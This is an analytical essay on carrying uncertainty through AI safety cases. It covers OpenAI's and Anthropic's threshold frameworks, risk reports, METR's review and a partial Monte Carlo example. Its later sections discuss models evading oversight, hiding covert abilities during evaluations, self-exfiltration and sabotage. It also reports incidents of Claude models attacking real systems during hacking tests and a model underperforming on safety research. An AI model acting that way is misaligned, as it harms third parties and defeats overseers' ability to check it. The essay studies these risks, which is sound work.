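# Propagating uncertainty through AI safety cases

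## Safety cases, capability thresholds and what a single score leaves out

Propagating uncertainty means carrying the uncertainty in each input of a calculation through to its result, so that the result is a range of values, some more likely than others, instead of a single number. In AI safety, the result that matters is a judgement about whether the risk is low enough to release a model or continue training it. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier developers, mostly make this judgement by testing a model for dangerous abilities and comparing its scores with a threshold they set beforehand. This comparison doesn't show the uncertainty in the scores or in each step from a score to real-world harm. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much that uncertainty matters and whether quantifying it would help or mislead.

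### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This definition follows *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from the British Ministry of Defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the ministry's own standard, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

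Safety cases were used in other industries before AI. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that a plant was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases were developed as an alternative. The burden of proof is on the developer, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until they find the argument convincing.

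A safety case is usually written as a tree. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk in a given setting. The subclaims below it imply the top claim if they are all true, and the evidence sits at the bottom. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The subclaims are that the model does not cross certain capability red lines, which the developer picks after consulting experts. For evidence, the developer offers test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) and a forecast of how much better the model might get after release. In an inability argument like this one, the developer claims that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if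 it tried. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

Critics of safety cases say that a good one is so hard to write and review that the exercise creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate about safety cases for AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026).

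### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Frontier developers mostly began with threshold frameworks, which are simpler than safety cases. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or other action. The developer evaluates the model, compares the result with the threshold, and applies the matching safeguards. If the safeguards are not good enough, it stops. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, found conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies it compared. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all built on capability thresholds.

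OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole procedure in 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then required its strictest security for all work with Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model meets the Critical threshold. Two days later it released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly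 strengthened protections.

That definition doesn't include how likely harm is. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take examples from older industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a model can increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage.

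The most obvious reason developers mostly chose capability thresholds is that they can test for them. A company can run a hacking test on its own model before anyone outside has used it, whereas a risk estimate also needs facts about attackers and defenders that no test of the model can supply. Koessler and colleagues call current risk estimates "highly unreliable". Capability thresholds are also easier to commit to, since a company can promise in advance what it will do once a model passes a given test. A promise to keep risk below a number is easier to get around, because the company that wants to release the model also produces the estimate. Capability thresholds are easier to audit, too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a risk threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a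 model crosses it. Two auditors can rerun a capability test, but they would find it much harder to agree on how many people want to attack a power grid.

The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company which sets its thresholds one by one may end up tolerating far more risk from one capability than from another. They also found that developers mainly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and hardly considered how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. They advise deciding on acceptable risk first, using it to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Buhl and colleagues similarly say that a safety case may rest on the claim that a model is below a capability threshold, but must then explain why models below it are safe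 enough.

### The chain from a score to harm

The tasks used to score a model's hacking ability are a small sample of everything a hacker does. A second run could also give a different score even if the model hasn't changed, because a model that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow.

The next link runs from the score to the model's true ability. The gap between them, called the elicitation gap, is the difference between what a model showed in testing and what it can do when its abilities are fully drawn out. Testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. The model may also do less than it can. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #194* that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Ability can also grow after the test, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of better prompting and better software around the model, plus some further training.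 The sketch lapses once improvements use up that allowance.

A model's capabilities create risk only through uplift, meaning how much access to the model raises a person's or group's chance of causing harm. A model that greatly helps an amateur may add little for a skilled hacker, and both could already use search engines and rival models. Risk also depends on whether anyone tries to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors as factors that matter alongside capability, and testing the model measures none of them. Safeguards such as filters and access limits stop some attempts, though attackers learn to get round them, and what remains is the residual risk. Finally, the damage from a successful attack depends on how well prepared society is and can vary enormously from one attack to the next.

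A crude formula ties the later links together. Let A be the number of attempts per year in which attackers turn to the model, u the average rise in an attempt's chance of success when the model helps, s the share of attempts in which safeguards block that help, and D the average damage from a success. The extra damage to expect in a year is then roughly

A × u × (1 − s) × D

The formula leaves out any attacks that nobody would have tried without the model, and it treats the averages as independent, but it is good enough to show how uncertainty builds up. Suppose an analyst knows each of the four factors only to within a factor of three either way. A filter that the analyst believes blocks 90% of attempts might then block 70%, or 97%. If all four estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel,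 and a factor of nine is more typical. But errors in risk estimates often share a cause. A developer that underestimates its model's ability may underestimate both the uplift and how easily the model gets past filters. Analysts can work out the combined spread by Monte Carlo propagation, which draws every input at random many times and computes the result each time.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two kinds of number

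The uncertainties in this chain include two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. For example, a newcomer to a city may not know how long the bus to the airport usually takes, but a month of rides would teach her the average. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation that would remain even if every parameter were known. A bus driver who has known the route for years still cannot say whether tomorrow's trip will take 35 minutes or 50.

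Uncertainty about whether testers drew out a model's full ability is epistemic, so better tests would help to reduce it. But no amount of testing will settle whether a capable group launches an attack in a particular year, because that uncertainty is at least partly aleatory. A developer can use this distinction to decide where another month of evaluation would reduce uncertainty.

People often confuse the probability of harm with the confidence that a claim about that probability is true. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues separates the two. Its safety objective is a probability, one in ten million per year. The developer must also explain how confident it is in every claim, including the claim that it has met the objective.

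Suppose a developer is 99% confident that it has. This does not mean a 1% chance of catastrophe. It means a 1% chance that the true risk lies above the limit, which risk analysts call the exceedance probability. How bad that is depends on how far above the limit the risk might lie. If the true figure in the bad case were one in a thousand per year, the average over both cases would be

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

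or about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the developer is wrong. A report that gave only the developer's best estimate would leave out the part that matters most.

### When a fixed line hides uncertainty

Fixed thresholds may still be reasonable. Suppose experts believe that models become dangerous at a score of 70, and a developer sets its threshold at 40. The 30-point gap is a safety margin, deliberately left to allow for error, and it may cover poor elicitation and many other problems. The developer has accounted for uncertainty without having to compute a distribution. A fixed threshold is also quick to apply and hard to argue with when a company wants to ship.

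If the developer publishes the 40 but not the 70, or never worked out the 70, neither outsiders nor its own board can tell whether the margin is generous or nonexistent. Nobody can tell whether the line is too strict, either. The allowance in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is better in this respect, because a reviewer can ask whether a year's worth of improvement is enough.

OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level. That is a sensible way to use a fixed threshold under uncertainty, and the later tests supported the decision. But the August announcement used the word "may" without giving a probability. A company that acts at a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold is far more cautious than one that waits for 50%, and the announcement's wording is consistent with either.

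### Practice in late 2026

Most company policies are still based on threshold frameworks, but this is changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was promising to change the framework. Anthropic has moved from capability thresholds towards risk reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that emerging AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management, or may even undermine it. In established risk management, analysts work out the likelihood and consequences of harm before anyone decides whether the risk is acceptable, whereas a capability threshold lets a developer go from test to decision without that step.

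Safety cases would, in principle, include what a single score leaves out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability, it says, brings unplanned complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. AISI wrote in 2024 that full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible because too many of the underlying research questions were open.

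The guidelines deal with doubt largely through procedures, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. A colleague from outside the work looks for holes in the safety case, independently assesses the risk and sets out both in a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered past its deadline. A newly found flaw that could invalidate the case is also grounds for a pause. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its latest models, amid growing reports of AI agents that gained access to sensitive areas and behaved in unexpected ways.

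A dissent report is a good way to find a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. But reviewers can't learn from the report alone how much risk is left once the team has replied, or how sure anyone is of that amount. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, has the same gap. One of its two principles is that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a demonstration can fail, and that would stop a model. But it can fail only if someone has said beforehand how much risk may remain and how confident the developer has to be that the risk is no higher.

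## Anthropic's move from capability thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used to base its safety decisions on capability thresholds. Since February 2026 it has also published regular judgements of how much risk remains, in words such as "low" and "very low". Over the same period it became less sure about its models, and the new method changed how that doubt affects its decisions.

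### Claude Opus 4 and what it takes to rule something out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards, called ASL-3, make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and make its weights (the trained numbers that determine what it does) harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared them early because it expected its next models to come closer to the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the extra protection.

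In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy also let Anthropic apply a higher standard without being sure that a model needed it. *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that Anthropic might loosen the protections on Opus 4 if it later concluded that the model was below the capability threshold.

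A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that has reached the level differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases. What differs is how much the company has to know before it applies them. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. A developer that goes by its best guess applies the safeguards once p passes one half. A developer that has to rule the threshold out applies them unless p is very small. How small depends on what each mistake costs. If needless safeguards cost c, and going without necessary ones costs L, then safeguards that work are worth applying whenever

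p > c / L

If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be a hundred times as bad as applying them, the developer should apply them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Under this rule a weak test can't clear a model, because a low score might reflect poor elicitation and so leaves that probability too high.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required its tests to leave a sixfold buffer of further scaling before a model might become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that figure, along with the tests it had specified in advance, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its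 techniques. Dropping a number that nobody could support was honest, but "sufficiently far" lets whoever writes the case choose the cut-off for p.

By February 2026 the company was struggling to make such a case. One threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had tried this format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

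### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made such risk reports a regular requirement. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the residual risk as well as its models' capabilities, give an overall rating, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. A new report is due every three to six months.

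Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, keeps the thresholds but changes their role. A table sets out four of them, covering known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of such weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide recommendations mostly call for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Earlier versions listed required controls for future models, an approach Anthropic came to find too rigid.

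Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of uncertainty about evaluations. It says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Of its reasons, it stresses competition most, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. So it no longer promises to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, concedes that the move away from hard commitments may upset people, and adds that the company could always revise the old ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep. It welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

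With Opus 4, doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards. Under version 3, the chief executive and another senior officer decide, and doubt is one of several things they consider. No rating triggers a pause by itself. Anthropic does promise to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

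Later versions also changed what the thresholds mean. In April Anthropic clarified that AI "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers getting twice as much done. In the July text's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision also settled a case that had come up in discussion, saying that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

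Under the July definition, Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, so doubt about the pace of progress keeps a model below the threshold. But it only has to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so a model can cross the threshold even when the cause is uncertain.

In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, which a model now crosses if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose skill is the main barrier. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about the paths it leaves out. A narrower threshold makes it easier to decide whether a model has crossed it, but the risk from those other paths remains. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally, and expects that if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold.

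### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, rated four threats. It rated both sabotage by the company's models and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the rating for novel weapons stated the level of risk separately from the uncertainty about it.

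METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed the part on automated research. Anthropic argued briefly that Opus 4.6 was far from automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI was a good early proxy for other fields. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show further gains, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

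The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that this answer could mean any probability from 0% to 50%. The survey would have looked just as reassuring if every employee had put the chance at 40%.

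METR also objected that Anthropic had contacted five of the 16 employees surveyed, who had first given a higher answer, to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could bias the result towards low risk, though it had no reason to believe that anyone had applied strong pressure. It also criticized the survey's wording, because Anthropic had told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next safety level, and had asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also argued that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set the direction, and that Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research was a good proxy for other fields.

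METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not establish that the risk was very low, and it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. This record of public use is good evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

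METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. In the original, METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had told METR in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, and the updated version omits that objection and a minor one. Both versions criticize the survey's design and the argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

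The August report had a more concrete measure. According to Mowshowitz, it introduced CoBench, a test of how many past technical problems at Anthropic a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic estimates that a model scoring about 85% could fully replace its research staff. Its most capable model at the time, an unreleased one known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, and its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mythos 5 was the more capable of the two but scored 4.5 points lower, so the test is probably noisy by at least that much. Model 2's gap of about 22 points to the 85% threshold is far larger. The threshold is a bigger weakness than the noise, because it depends on a judgement about what counts as replacing a researcher. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledged some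 of the difficulty, saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

### The misalignment argument of August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long and describes the situation on July 15. Its most formal part deals with misalignment, which Anthropic defines roughly as a computation inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition excludes honest mistakes. The threat is that a model could use wide access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such an outcome, including hidden flaws in code and a model copying itself to outside computers.

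The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs the argument. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations after countermeasures, and splits it into three parts. The first, which Anthropic calls covered risk, is harm through the eight pathways from misalignment that arises on its own. The second is harm through unlisted pathways, and the third is harm from misalignment that someone introduced deliberately.

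Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment behind it. The company may already know of the misalignment or not. If it doesn't, the misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or it may depend on context and appear only under particular conditions. For each kind,

risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H the harm to expect if it does, and U the share of that harm that countermeasures fail to prevent. Numbered claims supply most of the values, all of them in words:

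| Kind of misalignment | P: probability | H: harm if it occurs | U: share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for P and H together (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them. Most of the other claims depend on it. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberate misalignment is low.

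Anthropic concludes from the claims about covered risk that this risk is very low, but nobody can calculate that result from them. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". In the second row of the table, one reader might take "very low" to mean 5% and another to mean one in 10,000, which changes the answer by a factor of 500 before either has interpreted "somewhat low". The row also has no value for H, although harm could be greatest when a model is severely misaligned in everything it does. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 too, arguing that pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has by definition escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have countered it.

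### How far the lines of evidence are independent

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for Claim 3, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". First, its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. Second, when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see, and it doubts that ordinary training would produce misalignment on that scale. Third, a model is unlikely to behave badly in use if it never did so in training. Fourth, Anthropic's alignment assessments, which look for bad behaviour before release, had many chances to find a problem, and Anthropic believes they still work when a model suspects a test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the second line weak but the four together reasonable.

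Four lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they can fail separately. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, an analyst gives a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. A sound model always looks fine on all four lines, and a misaligned one has a one-in-five chance of looking fine on each. If the lines are independent, a misaligned model looks fine on all of them with probability

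0.2⁴ = 0.0016

and after four clean results the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about one in 5,600. "Very unlikely" would be a fair description.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities and can therefore look fine on everything. The probability of four clean results from a misaligned model becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.10

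and the chance that the model is misaligned falls only to about one in 90, more than 60 times as high as before. Six more lines of evidence of the same kind would barely lower it. All these inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for others: once a few lines of evidence agree, nearly all the remaining risk comes from whatever could defeat them together.

Claim 1 in Anthropic's argument is meant to rule out that possibility. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that Claim 1 might be wrong and that many of its other claims would fail if it were. Anthropic supports Claim 1 with evidence that models do badly at tasks such as disguising their actions and working through problems without writing down their reasoning. But this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hold back. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection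 to the alignment assessments. Anthropic argues that these are only partially undermined when a model knows it is being tested. Mowshowitz replies that they are undermined much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case where their reliability matters most.

The lines of evidence depend on Claim 1 to different degrees. Anthropic can study whether ordinary training tends to produce severe misalignment without trusting a model's good behaviour, because this is partly a question about training. The record of earlier models and the assessment of the current one are much less independent of each other, because Anthropic looked for the same signs in models that it trained in similar ways. If its methods missed a flaw in one model, they could easily miss it in the next, so it would be fair to count these two as little more than one line of evidence.

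Much of the confidence may come from a prior judgement about today's models rather than from this evidence. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current alignment assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If so, the 10% in the example is far too high and Anthropic's conclusion may well be right. But the conclusion would then rest on that prior judgement, which will be harder to defend with each more capable model.

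Claim 5 has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need more than one attempt to do serious harm, that many of its attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that staff would catch at least one and then fix the problem. More attempts make detection more likely if each has an independent chance of being caught, but if they all fall in the same blind spot in the company's monitoring, a hundred may be no easier to detect than one.

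### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" in its August 14 report. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution.

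The disclosures concerned three incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic found them only in a retrospective review, which it began after a similar failure at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office said the review covered 141,006 test runs and asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Anthropic judged that the actions were misaligned but narrow in scope. The models never went beyond trying to solve the exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never hid what they had done. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that it might do real harm.

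The incidents show that the models will sometimes take harmful actions, which bears on the level of risk. They also show that Anthropic can fail to notice, which bears on how much to trust any argument that it would have seen a problem. Anthropic's explanation emphasises uncertainty, and the failure to notice is the strongest support for it. Mowshowitz makes the same point by asking whether the company is sure it would notice next time. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which involved Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute.

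Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty makes sense when risk means expected harm, since the bad cases account for most of the average. But a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the models have become more dangerous or has become less sure that they are safe. Greater danger would call for stronger safeguards, while greater uncertainty would call for better evidence. In February, Anthropic had distinguished between the two when it rated the risk from novel weapons.

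"Low" may have been the lowest rating the company could give anyway. The total risk is a sum, so it cannot be smaller than its largest part, and Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low". If the word means the same thing throughout, the total was at least "low" even before considering the incidents. Mowshowitz draws this conclusion and is inclined to say "medium".

According to Mowshowitz, the August report also corrects a February rating from "very low" to "low" in its section on chemical and biological weapons. In the same section, Anthropic disclosed that its misuse filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The February rating came without a range to show readers that it might change.

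### Verbal ratings and numbers

Anthropic describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are words, and the company has had trouble using them consistently. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the scale was too coarse to show a change that the company considered worth reporting. In June, the summary of the system card for Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a new model, first described the alignment risk as "low". On June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the text. Seven weeks later, in August, the rating did change to "low", which Axios treated as news. Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have missed the change.

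Other fields have attached numbers to such words. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. A 10% chance of severe misalignment in a widely used model would be alarming, so Anthropic presumably means something much smaller. Readers have to guess how much smaller, and so do Anthropic's staff when they combine one another's claims.

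There is still a serious case for stating risk in words rather than numbers. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations. A figure such as 0.03% would look like a measurement, and people would compare it with aviation failure rates that are based on decades of data. METR's doubts about the survey also apply here, because employees who misjudge how much AI helps them will not judge more accurately when asked for a percentage.

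But a percentage would have made their misjudgements easier to detect. METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let respondents enter any figure. Either change would have distinguished an employee who saw almost no chance from one who saw a 40% chance, and Anthropic could have compared the answers with what happened three months later. Even without a precise estimate, Anthropic could also publish the range of probabilities it means by "very low" and "low" in its overall ratings, and how sure it is that the true risk falls within that range. It has already been willing to state and revise rough numerical judgements elsewhere, in the doubled rate of progress and the 85% line for CoBench.

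## A worked example: the same model judged by a point estimate and by a distribution

A developer that wanted to publish a range instead of a word like "low" would first have to calculate one. The method is the same whether the inputs come from careful studies or from guesses, so the example below illustrates it using only invented numbers for the model, its attackers and its safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help criminals with a certain kind of cyberattack. Its risk threshold is 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century. It expects attackers to try the model 10 times a year. In tests that imitate such attacks, the model succeeded in 0.002 of its attempts, or two in a thousand. The testers suspect that they did not draw out its full ability and that determined attackers would do 1.5 times as well. The safeguards let about a tenth of attempts through.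 The number of harmful events to expect in a year is then

10 × 0.002 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.003

This is less than a third of the limit, so the model passes.

Each of the four inputs is a median, so the developer thinks the true value is as likely to be higher as lower. But multiplying single numbers implicitly treats them all as certain, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) pointed out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper on why we see no sign of other civilizations. In their toy example, nine unknown factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. If every factor is 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. Single estimates made a low outcome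 look virtually impossible in this example, but in a safety decision the high outcomes are the ones to worry about.

### Giving each input a range

The developer now gives each input an error factor to show how far off it might be. NASA's *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, defines the error factor as the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 3 means a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the median and three times it.

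| Input | Median | Error factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Measured success rate | 0.002 | 3 | 0.0007 to 0.006 |
| Elicitation multiplier | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 to 3 |
| Fraction that gets past safeguards | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 to 0.4 |

An elicitation multiplier below 1 allows for the possibility that the tests were easier than real attacks.

The developer also chooses a lognormal shape for each distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity is then as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. A lognormal quantity can't be negative, and it has a long tail of high values. But it can exceed 1, which makes no sense for the fraction that gets past the safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) avoids this problem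 by using bounded distributions for probabilities. In this example, only about one draw in 300 exceeds 1, and capping those draws at 1 would lower the average result by less than 1%. The lognormal is worth keeping because it gives an exact answer to check the simulation against.

### The Monte Carlo steps

1. For each input, draw a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
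2. Convert it into a value for the input, which is the median times F^(z/1.645), where F is the error factor. The 1.645 is there because 5% of a bell curve lies above that point, so a z of 1.645 gives the top of the 90% range.
3. Multiply the four values and record the result.
4. Repeat, say, 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. Their average is the mean, the 9,500th is the 95th percentile, and the share above 0.01 is the exceedance probability.

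One round might produce z values of 0.5, −0.3, 1.0 and 1.2. These give 14 attempts, a success rate of 0.0016, a multiplier of 2.3 and a filter that lets 27% of attempts through. The product is 0.014, which is over the limit, although every input is well inside its range.

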